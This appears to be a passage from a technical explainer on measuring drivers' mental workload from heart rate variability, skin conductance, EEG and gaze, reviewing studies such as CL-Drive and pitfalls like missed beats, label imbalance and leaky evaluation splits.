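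Heart rate variability gives better evidence about the vagus nerve than heart rate does. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) reports that vagal signals take effect in less than a second and sympathetic signals in more than five. The vagus nerve can therefore change the interval from one beat to the next. Its activity falls as a person breathes in, which speeds up the heart, and rises again as they breathe out. When mental load weakens vagal control, these changes become smaller. A faster heart rate also reduces variability, because it leaves less time between beats for the interval to vary.

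This is why researchers usually expect mental load to raise heart rate and reduce its variability. *Characterizing eye gaze and mental workload for assistive device control* cites several earlier experiments that found this pattern, including one in a flight simulator.

### RMSSD and the missed beat

The most common short-term measure of variability is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For N beat intervals, RR₁ to RR_N, the formula is:

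RMSSD = √[ Σ (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² ÷ (N − 1) ]

In an invented example, the driver's five intervals between heartbeats before the call are 800, 830, 810, 850 and 820 ms. The successive differences are +30, −20, +40 and −30 ms. Their squares are 900, 400, 1,600 and 900, which average 950. RMSSD is the square root of that average, about 31 ms. During the call, the intervals are 760, 770, 755, 770 and 760 ms. RMSSD falls to about 13 ms, and heart rate rises from 73 to 79 beats per minute.

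Suppose that, before the call, the driver twists to check a mirror and an electrode shifts, so the software misses the R peak between the 830 ms and 810 ms intervals. It records them as one interval of 1,640 ms, and the series becomes 800, 1,640, 850 and 820 ms. The successive differences are then +840, −790 and −30 ms, and RMSSD rises from 31 to 666 ms.

A longer recording reduces the error but does not remove it. In a minute of otherwise clean data with the same variability, this one missed beat would raise RMSSD to about 140 ms but lower average heart rate by only about one beat per minute. A false extra beat distorts RMSSD less because it splits an interval instead of doubling it. Since low variability is the expected sign of load, an uncorrected missed beat could make a driver under heavy load appear relaxed.

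Researchers can estimate a missing beat from its neighbours. Beats that truly come early are harder to correct because, according to Shaffer and Ginsberg, one early beat can disturb the next 10 to 30.

RMSSD may need less data than the 2 to 5 minutes usually quoted for heart rate variability. Shaffer and Ginsberg review proposals for windows of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. In the largest study they describe, with 3,387 adults, RMSSD over two minutes had a correlation of 0.986 with RMSSD over four to five minutes. But nearly all of this evidence comes from people at rest. A driver who moves between conversation, silence and a difficult merge within one minute may have no steady RMSSD to measure.

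### Slow rhythms, fast rhythms and breathing

The Fourier transform can split a series of beat intervals into frequency bands, as it does with an EEG signal. High-frequency power covers rhythms between 0.15 and 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 to 7 seconds, and mostly reflects the vagus nerve's response to breathing. Low-frequency power covers 0.04 to 0.15 Hz, or one cycle every 7 to 25 seconds. The sympathetic and parasympathetic nerves can both contribute to it, and so can the reflex that steadies blood pressure.

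Measuring the strength of a rhythm requires a recording of several cycles, and Shaffer and Ginsberg give six as a working minimum. Six cycles take 6 × 25 = 150 seconds at the slow end of the low-frequency band and about 40 seconds at the slow end of the high-frequency band. Conventional minimum recordings are two minutes for low-frequency power and one minute for high-frequency power. *A Novel Smartphone App*, a validity study, favoured at least three minutes for either. With any of these windows, the estimate would mostly describe the driver's state before the takeover request.

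Breathing rate can affect the power in both bands. At 15 breaths a minute (0.25 Hz), breathing's effect on the heart falls in the high-frequency band. A driver speaking in long sentences might take only eight breaths a minute (0.13 Hz), which would move this effect into the low-frequency band. The ratio of low- to high-frequency power would then rise even if the conversation were effortless. Slower or deeper breathing can also change RMSSD without changing the general level of vagal activity. This is one way a spoken n-back task can disturb heart measures.

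Researchers long used that ratio, written LF/HF, as an index of the balance between sympathetic and parasympathetic activity. Shaffer and Ginsberg report that this use has been strongly challenged, because parasympathetic activity accounts for about half the variation in low-frequency power and the two systems often do not act as opposites. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* found that the ratio still distinguished levels of load in 75% of the studies that examined it, compared with 67% for heart rate, although differences in breathing could account for some of those results.

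### A chest electrode or a watch

A smartwatch usually measures the pulse optically. It shines light into the skin of the wrist and records how much returns, which changes as blood arrives with each beat. The pulse wave is rounded, so its peak is harder to locate than the R peak of an ECG. The pulse also travels down the arm, and its timing and shape change as blood vessels tighten or relax, so equal intervals between heartbeats can become unequal at the wrist.

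These small timing errors affect some measures much more than others. One comparison cited by Shaffer and Ginsberg found that optical and ECG results differed by less than 6% for most variability measures but by 29.9% for pNN50, the percentage of successive intervals that differ by more than 50 ms. Quigley and colleagues add that agreement between the two methods is acceptable to good at rest, worsens with physical activity and varies considerably between devices.

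A watch may therefore be adequate for average heart rate but doubtful for RMSSD while the driver is steering. Its readings might improve once the car takes over the steering and the driver's hands are still, but this change in signal quality could be mistaken for a change in load.

Chest sensors also fail in ordinary use. In *A multimodal dataset for various forms of distracted driving*, Taamneh, Tsiamyrtzis and colleagues (2017) recorded 68 people in a simulator with a wireless chest strap. In total, 5.2% of the heart-rate data lay below 40 beats per minute and 2.3% above 120, which they attributed to straps losing contact or sliding. They rejected any recording with a value outside those limits, removing 49 of 457.

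### Sweat as an electrical signal

Sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands, while both sympathetic nerves and the vagus nerve affect heart rate. Skin conductance is therefore a more specific measure of sympathetic activity. A sensor applies a tiny voltage between two electrodes and measures the current. Sweat conducts well because it contains salt, so conductance rises as the glands fill. Conductance is measured in microsiemens (µS), and 5 µS corresponds to a resistance of 200,000 ohms.

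Skin conductance has a slow part, the skin conductance level, which drifts over tens of seconds or minutes, and a fast part, skin conductance responses, which are brief rises on top of that level. Each response typically starts one to three seconds after a stimulus, peaks a second or more later and fades over several more seconds. If a client asks the driver an awkward question and conductance climbs from 5.0 to 5.3 µS, then settles at 5.1 µS, the response measures 0.3 µS and the level has risen by 0.1 µS.

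Software can use filters to separate the slow and quick changes in skin conductance, then count the quick rises that exceed a small threshold. Counting them becomes difficult when stimuli come close together, as n-back items often do, because a new response starts before the previous one has faded. A more elaborate method assumes that every burst of nerve activity produces a response of the same shape, and estimates the series of bursts that would best reproduce the recording.

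Electrode placement matters because sweat glands function differently across the body. The palms and soles have dense glands that respond strongly to mental and emotional arousal. Glands on the wrist and abdomen play a larger role in cooling the body, so readings there tend to be less sensitive to mental load, such as a phone call, and more sensitive to warmth from the car's heater. A wrist sensor is easy to wear, and an abdominal one stays clear of the steering wheel, though a seat belt may press on it. The sole of the left foot can be a good compromise in an automatic car because the driver rarely uses that foot.

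The palm gives a strong skin conductance signal, but drivers need their hands. Taamneh and colleagues placed a sensor on the palm and found that 8.7% of readings exceeded their upper limit for resistance, which suggested poor contact. Their screening removed 67 of 405 palm recordings. They also used a thermal camera, which shows active sweat pores between the nose and upper lip as small cold spots. The camera required no electrodes on the hands, but the method failed for nine men with facial hair.

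Temperature and movement affect every site to some degree. A driver who has just hurried to the car on a hot day may have a high skin conductance level for many minutes, and gripping the wheel can press the electrodes against the skin. Events on the road also raise arousal. *Multimodal characterization of male drivers' affect-relevant and workload-related responses* reports that heart rate often rises sharply when drivers enter a tunnel, and that skin conductance fluctuates strongly under stress. In 2025, Halin and colleagues tested whether skin measures of cognitive distraction also work in different traffic conditions and with cruise control on.

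### One experiment with all four signals

In *Assessment of Drivers' Mental Workload by Multimodal Measures*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded heart, skin, brain and eye measures from the same 24 men, which makes the measures easier to compare. The men's average age was 24.5. Each drove a simulator at about 80 km/h for an hour on three separate days, once with no extra task, once with 1-back and once with 2-back, in an order that varied between drivers. For the 1-back and 2-back tasks, they heard a series of numbers and responded with a button on the steering wheel, so speech could not disturb their breathing.

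The tasks increased mental load as intended. Average NASA-TLX scores were 32 with no task, 42 with 1-back and 52 with 2-back, and drivers answered the 2-back task more slowly and less accurately than the 1-back task. The researchers averaged each physiological measure over the drive. In the table, SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats, and pNN20 is pNN50 with a limit of 20 ms.

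| Measure | No task | 1-back | 2-back | Conditions that differed significantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delta power (µV²/Hz) | 3.36 | 4.55 | 3.83 | All three |
| Theta power (µV²/Hz) | 2.15 | 2.31 | 3.78 | None |
| Alpha power (µV²/Hz) | 1.49 | 2.48 | 2.10 | None |
| Beta power (µV²/Hz) | 1.42 | 1.28 | 2.27 | None |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.61 | None |
| Distance between fixations (pixels) | 220 | 205 | 176 | No task and 2-back |
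| Blinks per second | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.52 | None |
| Saccades per second | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.50 | None |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 79.5 | 89.1 | 89.2 | No task and either n-back |
| Beat interval (ms) | 706 | 676 | 636 | None (overall p = 0.133) |
| SDNN (ms) | 283 | 314 | 419 | None |
| RMSSD (ms) | 40 | 55 | 77 | All three |
| pNN20 | 62% | 54% | 53% | None |
| pNN50 | 49% | 32% | 33% | No task and either n-back |
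| LF/HF ratio | 4.88 | 4.53 | 5.12 | None |
| Skin conductance level (µS) | 4.49 | 6.57 | 5.39 | All three |
| Skin conductance responses (µS) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1-back and either of the others |

Heart rate was about 10 beats per minute higher with either n-back task than with no task, but it did not distinguish 1-back from 2-back. Delta power, RMSSD and skin conductance level separated all three conditions, but only RMSSD kept changing in the same direction as the task got harder. Skin conductance level peaked during 1-back, so a moderate rise could mean that load was still increasing or that it had passed the medium level. Skin responses were the same size during 2-back as with no task.

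Huang and colleagues interpret the fall in skin measures at 2-back as insensitivity to high load. They cite an on-road study by Mehler and colleagues in which skin conductance rose with the first increases in difficulty and then levelled off. That plateau differs from the fall Huang and colleagues found, which may have other explanations. Some drivers may have stopped trying on the 2-back items they found too hard. Recording on different days also adds variation from room temperature and electrode contact. A takeover study from 2026 also found weaker skin responses under load, so the direction of change is less dependable than the link between effort and sweating suggests.

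RMSSD is usually expected to fall with load, but here it nearly doubled. pNN50 fell, although both measures come from the same successive differences and normally correlate strongly. A few very large differences, such as those caused by missed beats, could raise RMSSD without raising pNN50. But missed beats cannot easily explain the SDNN values, which are implausibly large for people sitting in a simulator. Isolated missed beats inflate RMSSD more than SDNN, and here SDNN was five to seven times as large as RMSSD.

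Something else may therefore have gone wrong in the recording or the calculation. The printed statistics contain errors too. For example, the test value for driving speed (F = 0.50) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.6, not the 0.011 given. With 17 physiological measures tested at a 5% threshold, about one false positive is likely even if load affected none of them. The rise in heart rate is more believable because it agrees with other experiments. The rise in RMSSD is weak evidence that higher heart rate variability is a sign of load.

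### How consistent are the heart measures?

*Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability Correlate with Clinical Reasoning Performance* describes another exception to the expected fall in variability. People who reported more load from the difficulty of a medical case had higher RMSSD (r = 0.69). The p-value of 0.040 implies a sample of only about nine, and the researchers tested many correlations. Participants reasoned aloud in some of the recorded sessions, so speech may have contributed.

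Time on task can also hide the effect of load. In *Cognitive tasks elicit mental fatigue and impair subsequent physical task endurance*, groups doing a 2-back task or a Stroop task, which requires people to ignore a misleading word, had higher heart rates and lower heart rate variability than a control group. Over four blocks, heart rate fell and variability rose across the groups. A driver an hour into a demanding call could therefore have a lower heart rate than at the start without having more spare capacity.

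Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues reviewed 32 driving studies published since 2015, 21 in simulators and 11 on real roads. Experiments that added a secondary task usually found changes in heart rate or heart rate variability. In one simulator study, harder mental arithmetic raised heart rate and lowered RMSSD but did not change SDNN. In another, RMSSD and SDNN both fell as an n-back task became harder. Several researchers, however, found such measures unhelpful and got better results from low- and high-frequency power.

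Results were less consistent when the load came from the road. Traffic produced a strong heart response in some drivers but not in others. Tunnel design and road geometry made little difference in several studies, and one road study found no significant heart response to traffic density or to the use of an autopilot feature. In a lane-changing study, LF/HF changed with posture and vibration and did not match the drivers' own ratings. For one study of road types, the review's text reports the shortest intervals between heartbeats on motorways, but its table of findings reports them on city roads.

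According to *Driving-Context Classification from Wearable Physiological and Motion Signals*, one difficulty is that studies find that heart rate variability changes with driving demand but rarely separate the effects of road context from those of workload.

Breathing rate was a weak measure of mental load on its own. Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues found little or no significant relation between the two in most studies, mainly because speech and other factors strongly affect breathing. In the arithmetic experiment, drivers breathed faster while driving, but harder sums made no further difference. A breathing sensor might be more useful for correcting heart measures, since it could show when a change in heart rate variability came from talking.

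The finding that heart rate rises at 1-back and then stops rising fits a wider pattern. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of research using a computer task that simulates parts of a pilot's work, concludes that heart rate variability distinguishes a task from rest well, but is less good at distinguishing levels of difficulty within the same task. This is a limitation in a car, which would need to detect overload and not just the presence of a second task.

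A fixed heart-rate threshold would be even less informative. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes a scale from a study of 28 industrial workers on which 70 to 100 beats per minute counts as low workload and 100 to 125 as moderate. All three average heart rates in Huang and colleagues' experiment would count as low, including the average for the 2-back drive. The scale covers physical as well as mental work, and lifting a heavy part raises the heart rate far more than remembering a number does.

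Variability also needs a personal reference value, as EEG does, preferably from a recent period when the driver had no other task. *Heart rate variability measurement and influencing factors* (Damoun, Amekran and colleagues, 2024) lists age, smoking, alcohol, time of day, noise and body position among the things that change it. An RMSSD of 25 ms might be normal for one driver and unusually low for another, or unusually low for a driver on one morning and normal for the same driver on another.

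Combining signals could help when a single one is ambiguous. Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues (2022), in *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, had drivers do an n-back task at two levels of difficulty in three traffic scenarios and interpreted the pattern across several physiological measures. A faster heart rate with wider pupils and unchanged breathing is better evidence of mental effort than a faster heart rate alone, although a sudden fright could produce much the same combination for a few seconds.

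## How is a load estimate computed from these signals?

Software aligns the heartbeat, brain rhythm and gaze signals in time, filters them, cuts them into short windows and reduces each window to numbers. A model trained on data from earlier drivers then converts the numbers into a load estimate, expressed as a class, such as "high load", or a score.

The public dataset CL-Drive is a convenient example because most of these steps are documented. For *Multimodal Brain-Computer Interface for In-Vehicle Driver Cognitive Load Measurement*, Angkan, Behinaein and colleagues (2023) recruited 23 volunteers for a driving simulator, but simulator sickness stopped two early, leaving 21. The drivers attempted nine three-minute scenarios. The first three were ordinary driving at 80 km/h on a highway, at night and in snow, and most of the others were manoeuvring exercises, such as a slalom, a three-point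 turn and a narrow alley. Every 10 seconds a sound prompted the driver to rate their load aloud on the nine-point Paas scale.

The drivers steered throughout, and their only other task was giving the ratings. Their load therefore came mainly from driving, rather than from conversation as it would during the contract call.

### Recording and lining up the signals

| Signal | Device | Samples per second | Features per window |
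| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | Muse S headband, four channels | 256 | 160 (40 per channel) |
| ECG | Shimmer unit on the chest and abdomen | 512 | 53 |
| Skin conductance | Shimmer unit on the left of the abdomen | 128 | 30 |
| Eye movements and pupils | Tobii glasses | 50 | 32 |

Each device samples at its own rate, so the software needs a shared clock to match the signals to each other and to the ratings. If the skin recording were ten seconds late, every skin response would be matched to the wrong rating.

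Poor logging can also lose useful information. *MultiMental-IAS* (Gül, Singh and Naik, 2026) recorded 23 people in a simulator under six conditions, including stressed and drowsy. The headband took 256 EEG samples a second, but the logging program typically saved only about 20. A recording can represent only rhythms slower than half its sampling rate, so much of the alpha band was lost. Further filtering removed the theta band too, leaving only delta.

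The program also ran more slowly in the drowsy condition, at about 11 samples a second, because the simulator needed more computing power to draw the night scene. A model could therefore have recognised "drowsy" from the sampling rate. Gül and colleagues prevented this by converting every recording to 10 samples a second.

### Filtering and cutting into windows

A filter keeps the useful frequencies and weakens the rest. For CL-Drive, Angkan and colleagues kept EEG between 0.4 and 75 Hz and removed the 60 Hz mains interference. They kept only 5 to 15 Hz of the ECG, which makes the R peaks stand out but distorts the rest of the heartbeat's shape. The EEG filter leaves in many artefacts from blinks and from jaw movements, which were frequent because the drivers had to speak every 10 seconds.

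Sensors also lose data. The headband's Bluetooth connection sometimes failed for about 30 seconds, and the researchers discarded the affected windows. They filled gaps in the ECG with a smooth curve, and gaps in the skin conductance and eye-tracking data by repeating the last value. A smooth curve across a heartbeat has no R peak, so filling a gap this way could create the kind of missed beat that inflates RMSSD.

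Gül and colleagues used a filter that leaves the signal's timing unchanged. This normally means running the filter forwards and then backwards over the recording, so a car estimating load live would have to use a different filter or wait for more data.

Angkan and colleagues then cut each three-minute scenario into 18 windows of 10 seconds, one for each rating. At 75 beats per minute, a window contains only 12 or 13 heartbeats, which is very few for measuring variability. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Driver Cognitive Load in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used 60-second windows for this reason. They centred each window on a heartbeat and moved ten beats along for the next. An estimate for the centre of a window would therefore arrive 30 seconds late, which is longer than most takeovers allow. Neighbouring windows also share about 52 of their 60 seconds, so thousands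 of them contain far less independent information than the same number of separate windows would.

### From a window to a list of numbers

A feature is one number that describes a window, such as average heart rate or largest pupil diameter. For each EEG channel, Angkan and colleagues computed 25 features from five measures of power in each of five bands. Another five features measure how evenly power is spread within each band. Six are simple statistics of the voltage, such as its average and variance, and the last four measure how complex or irregular the signal is.

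One of those four, Hjorth mobility, compares how fast the voltage changes with how much it varies overall:

mobility = √(variance of the signal's rate of change ÷ variance of the signal)

Mobility is higher when the EEG contains faster rhythms, so it should fall when a driver's theta power grows and alpha power shrinks. It therefore carries some of the same information as the band-power features, as many of the 53 heart features overlap with each other.

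With all four signals, each window becomes a list of 275 numbers, called features. The dataset has thousands of windows but only 21 drivers, so some features will correlate with the ratings by chance or because of one driver's habits. Angkan and colleagues did not select among the features before training.

### Comparing drivers with themselves

Two drivers under the same load can have very different heart rates, so most systems adjust, or normalise, the features for each driver. Angkan and colleagues recorded a two-minute baseline before each scenario and divided each feature by its baseline average. A driver whose heart rate rises from 70 to 84 beats per minute would get a value of 1.2. Division works less well for features with a baseline near zero, such as the average voltage of a filtered EEG signal, because a tiny change in the baseline can greatly change the result.

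They followed this with a z-score, which expresses a value x as its distance from a mean μ in units of the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

The load estimate depends on which data are used to calculate μ and σ, and Angkan and colleagues do not specify this. In an invented example, a driver's heart rate averages 74 beats per minute during a quiet half hour and 86 during a half-hour call. A reading of 77 from the quiet half hour is below the whole drive's mean of 80, which correctly suggests low load. But a car interpreting that reading before the call has data only from the quiet period, where the mean is 74, so the same reading wrongly suggests raised load.

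Normalising with the whole recording therefore uses information from the future. It also benefits from the experiment's design. When half of a recording is easy and half is hard, the driver's overall mean falls between the two levels, so an above-average reading is a good sign of high load. On an uneventful commute, about half of readings are also above average, so a model that had learned this rule would report high load for much of the journey.

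A car could use a baseline from earlier in the drive or from previous drives, although the driver might have been on the phone then too. Gül and colleagues tried a method that needs no baseline. They subtracted each raw signal's average within each 10-second window, and took μ and σ only from the training data. For the headband's optical pulse signal, whose level depends on how the sensor touches the skin, this roughly doubled accuracy for new drivers, which had been no better than chance. The method would suit skin conductance less well, because it removes the slowly varying level, which often changes with load.

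### What "high load" means in the data

A model learns from labelled examples, and in CL-Drive the labels come from the drivers' ratings. Angkan and colleagues counted ratings of 1 to 4 as low load and 5 to 9 as high. In a three-class version, they counted 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 9 as high.

These divisions produce classes of unequal size. In the published table of 2,909 ratings, 1,801 are 5 or above, so a program that always answered "high" would be right 62% of the time. One of the paper's classifiers, a support vector machine using EEG alone, had almost exactly the same accuracy. In the three-class version, always answering "medium" would be right 41% of the time.

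The counts also depend on how researchers prepare the data. In *Efficient Modality Fusion Framework for Driver Cognitive Load Classification*, Park, Wang and Jeong count 1,604 medium windows out of 3,074 in the same dataset, so always guessing "medium" would be right 52% of the time.

On the Paas scale, 5 means "neither low nor high", but the two-class version counts it as "high". About 15% of the ratings (450) are 5s. Counting them as "low" would make "low" the majority class instead of "high", with 54% of the ratings. Drivers who reported a middling load would then be assigned to the opposite class, even though their physiology was the same.

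Other researchers label windows by the difficulty of the task, but these labels often disagree with people's own ratings of their load. *GazeMind* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.45 between such ratings and the difficulty the experimenters set. The paper reasonably treats this as evidence that the ratings are meaningful, but a correlation of that size leaves many cases in which the two differ. In *Measuring Cognitive Workload Using Multimodal Sensors* (2022), NASA-TLX ratings showed that some tasks designed to be easy and hard did not produce different levels of load. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) found that EEG estimates could disagree with both task difficulty and self-report.

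Performance could be a third reference, but drivers can maintain it by trying harder, or let it fall because they have stopped trying. None of these measures is the true load, so 90% accuracy means only that a model agrees 90% of the time with the measure its developers chose.

Angkan and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports are subjective but argue that their models' strong predictions suggest the labels are reliable. That argument would hold only if load were the only thing that affected both the signals and the ratings.

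### Elapsed time, steering and other shortcuts

In CL-Drive, all participants probably drove the harder scenarios later. Angkan and colleagues do not say that the order was fixed, but they describe scenarios that "progressively increase in difficulty", show the sessions running in numerical order and do not mention randomising them.

The scenario number alone can predict most of the labels. In the table of ratings, only 7% of ratings in the first scenario and 21% in the second were 5 or above, compared with 67% in the third and 93% in the ninth. A rule that assigned "low" to the first two scenarios and "high" to the other seven would match 79% of the labels. This rule was chosen with the ratings already known, but it uses no signal from the body and is slightly more accurate than the best two-class model that Angkan and colleagues tested on unseen drivers (76%).

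A model does not receive the scenario number, but its input signals might contain similar information. Over more than an hour, drivers tire, sweat collects under electrodes and the headband shifts. The fresh baseline before each scenario should cancel some of this drift, but not the effects of movement. A slalom or a three-point turn involves far more steering and head-turning than driving on a straight highway. Steering adds muscle activity to the ECG, and looking around a tight corner directly changes the gaze features. A model that relied on such cues would be of little use when the car does the steering.

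Researchers could check for this by giving the scenarios in random order, or by training a second model on elapsed time and steering alone. If the second model did as well as the first, the body signals would have added nothing to the estimate.

Gül and colleagues tested a shortcut of this kind. They made 28 of the 30 recordings in the drowsy condition at night, and nearly all recordings in the other conditions in daylight. When they gave the model data on light, snow and traffic as well as the car's motion, its score for new drivers rose from 0.41 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left these extra data out of their main results. Some body signals had a similar problem, because drivers in the stressed condition had climbed stairs beforehand, which raises heart rate without any mental load.

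*Driver Cognitive Load Estimation in Conditional Driving With Aligned Attention-Enabled Multimodal Fusion* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss dataset in which the label is tied even more closely to the person. The dataset has recordings of 88 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Half counted backwards aloud throughout and were labelled "high", and the other half only supervised the car and were labelled "low". Each person therefore has only one label, so a model can succeed by recognising the person if windows from the same person appear in both training and test data. It might also detect talking, since only one group spoke and breathing was one of the signals.

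### Training on features or on raw signals

During training, the model estimates a probability for each class, and an algorithm adjusts it to reduce its errors. The usual measure of error for a neural network is cross-entropy, which for one window is:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct class)

If the driver said "six", the loss is 0.22 when the model gave "high" a probability of 0.8 and 1.61 when it gave "high" a probability of 0.2, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

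Angkan and colleagues tried nine classical methods on the hand-made features. XGBoost, which did best on average in random-split tests, builds a long series of decision trees. One tree might separate windows first by heart rate and then by pupil size. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

They also trained two convolutional networks, which can work without hand-made features. These networks slide short patterns along the raw signal and measure how well each one matches, and training adjusts the patterns. A pattern must be long enough for the rhythm it should detect. In *Neuro-Informed Joint Learning Enhances Cognitive Workload Decoding in Portable BCIs*, Yang, Feng and Chen (2025) used four pattern lengths on the CL-Drive EEG, from 16 to 128 samples. The longest lasts half a second, enough for one cycle of a 2 Hz wave. They also trained the network to reconstruct a smoothed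 copy of its input, which encourages it to learn lasting patterns instead of momentary noise.

They used only the last two seconds of data before each rating, so that the signals and the rating would describe the same moment. This makes sense for EEG, but a skin conductance response might barely have begun in that time.

Raw signals contain information that hand-made features leave out, but a network needs many examples to learn which parts are useful. In Angkan and colleagues' two-class tests, both networks did better on average with hand-made features than with raw signals. In *UniPhyNet*, Qiu and Selvan (2025) designed a larger network for raw CL-Drive signals and improved on those raw-signal results. XGBoost with hand-made features still scored higher in their two-class random-split comparison using EEG, ECG and skin conductance, although they present their network as outperforming feature-based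 models.

Shi and colleagues turned each minute of ECG into a spectrogram, an image of how the signal's frequencies change over time, and gave it to a network designed for images. For comparison, they also trained networks on 70 hand-made heart features. The spectrogram preserves the shape and timing of individual beats, which a summary such as RMSSD discards. But the shape of a heartbeat differs from person to person, so some of the extra information may identify the driver.

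### Combining the signals

In early fusion, developers join the features from all signals into one list and train one model on it. Angkan and colleagues did this with their classical methods. The model can then learn combinations, such as a faster heart rate together with wider pupils, but a sensor failure is a problem because it leaves part of the list missing.

In late fusion, each signal has its own model and the system combines their outputs. If the EEG model gives "high" a probability of 0.70, the heart model 0.40 and the skin model 0.64, the average is 0.58 and the estimate is "high". If the EEG headband slips off, the system can average the other two, which gives 0.52. Late fusion handles missing sensors better but loses detail, since each model has already reduced its signal to one number.

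Many recent networks use an intermediate method. Each signal has its own encoder, a part of the network that converts it into learned features, and a shared part combines the features. Gül and colleagues found that a trained combining stage of this kind did better for new drivers than averaging probabilities.

CogFormer, the network that Wang and colleagues developed, has one encoder each for ECG, skin conductance and breathing. They left out eye tracking because drivers at Level 3 may be looking at something other than the road. The encoders are transformers, a type of network built around a calculation called attention:

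attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the network computes from the signals, and d is the length of each row in Q and K. The network compares each moment in Q with every moment in K. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to take a weighted average of V. In self-attention, all three tables come from one signal. In what Wang and colleagues call aligned attention, Q might come from the heart signal and K and V from the skin signal, so that the network can pick out the skin activity most relevant to a change in heartbeat. *Real-Time Driver Cognitive Workload Recognition*, by Yang, Wu and colleagues, had already used a similar method, cross-attention, to estimate driver workload.

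By the usual definitions, CogFormer uses intermediate fusion, because it joins the encoded signals before a single classifier makes the decision. Wang and colleagues describe it as decision-level (late) fusion. Removing both the separate encoders and the aligned attention lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points in tests on drivers who were also in the training data.

CogFormer uses windows of 1, 3 or 5 seconds. One second contains one or two heartbeats and a fraction of a breath, too little to measure heart rate variability or breathing rate. The network must use other information, perhaps the level of skin conductance or the shape of the heartbeat, and both differ between people even at the same load.

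Park and colleagues applied self-attention to EEG and ECG separately, then cross-attention in both directions, and joined all four results. In a random-split test with two classes, this method was about 3 percentage points more accurate than simply joining the encoded signals. Self-attention without cross-attention was slightly worse than simple joining.

Early fusion has also returned, now with transformers. In *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, Gkikas, Arzate Cruz and colleagues (2026) stretched all their raw signals to the same length and stacked them as 18 parallel channels for one transformer. They tried all 31 combinations of EEG, ECG, skin conductance, breathing and blood oxygen in 11 people. Adding signals did not consistently help, and in a video game task EEG alone did better than any pair of signals. The group was small,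 but the result is a reason to test whether each sensor improves the estimate before asking drivers to wear it.

### A class or a score

Most of these models output a probability for each class, and the system reports the most likely class. The probability measures the model's confidence in that class, not the amount of load. A probability of 0.9 for "high" indicates high confidence that the window belongs with those rated 5 or above, but the driver may have been at 5 or at 9.

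Some researchers train models to estimate load as a quantity rather than a discrete level. *Quantitative Estimation of Driver Cognitive Workload* takes this approach because discrete levels make it difficult to decide when control should pass between car and driver. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (2026) trained EEG models to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual scores, then judged them by the correlation between the two. Correlation shows whether the estimate rises and falls with load, but it would be perfect even if every estimate were exactly two points too low. A car designed to act when load passed 7 would then do nothing until actual load passed 9.

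## How accurate are the estimates for a driver the system has never seen?

A cognitive load model in a car would probably have to interpret signals from a driver who wasn't in its training data. Models are less accurate for such drivers than many published scores suggest. In CL-Drive, a simulator dataset with 21 drivers, one model identified which of three load levels a driver was under in 74% of time windows when its training data included other windows from the same drivers. For new drivers, it was right in 47% of windows.

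### Why the test design decides the score

Researchers score a model on windows they kept out of its training. For a random-split test, they shuffle all the windows and set some aside, so nearly every driver appears in both the training and the test data. A leave-one-subject-out test more closely matches a car with a new owner, because researchers set aside everything from one driver and train on the others, repeating this for each driver in turn.

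Windows from one driver resemble each other for many reasons besides load, such as the shape of the heartbeat or the fit of a headband. Suppose one driver has a skin conductance of about 9 µS throughout a hard drive and another has about 3 µS throughout an easy one. A model could learn that 9 µS means high load and 3 µS low load. It would then be right about every test window from these two drivers, but wrong about a third driver who has 9 µS when relaxed. Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage, because the training data contain information about the test data that a model would not have in real use.

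Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, measured the effect by training more than 100,000 neural networks on EEG recordings. One task was to distinguish healthy people from people with Parkinson's disease, and another was to distinguish healthy people from people with either of two kinds of dementia. In both, each person had the same label throughout. With random splits, three of the four network designs came close to 100% accuracy on these tasks. When tested on people not in the training data, the best design had a median accuracy of 85% for Parkinson's disease and 58% for dementia.

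In their third task, everyone moved or imagined moving each fist, so recognising the person did not reveal the label, and the gap between the two kinds of test was much smaller. None of these recordings concerned workload, but a driving experiment has the same structure as the medical tasks if half the drivers do an extra task and half do not.

A model can also identify which part of a session a window came from. N-back experiments usually run in blocks at one level of difficulty, and the EEG drifts slowly, so neighbouring windows look alike and share a label. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) compares tests that kept each block whole with tests that split blocks between training and test data, using three n-back EEG datasets with 74 people.

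The choice of test changed accuracy by up to 12.7% for a classifier that compares the way electrode signals vary together against an average pattern for each class, and by up to 30.4% for one that learns its own combinations of electrodes in several frequency bands. Both figures come from 95% confidence intervals, so typical differences were probably smaller. Splitting the blocks can also change which classifier looks best, because it favours some more than others. A leave-one-subject-out test avoids this particular problem by keeping all of a driver's blocks together.

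A leave-one-subject-out test can still overstate accuracy if the test driver's data influence training. A neural network trains in many rounds, and developers often stop at the round that does best on data outside the training set. If those data come from the test driver, the published score comes from the round that happened to suit that driver. Del Pup and colleagues compared this practice with a stricter one that used different people for stopping and for scoring. A fairly large network scored highest on the medical tasks under the looser practice, with a median accuracy of 100% for Parkinson's disease, but the smallest network did best under the stricter one. A full version of the stricter test on 21 drivers needs 21 × 20 = 420 training runs instead of 21, which may be why many researchers skip it.

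### Scores on CL-Drive

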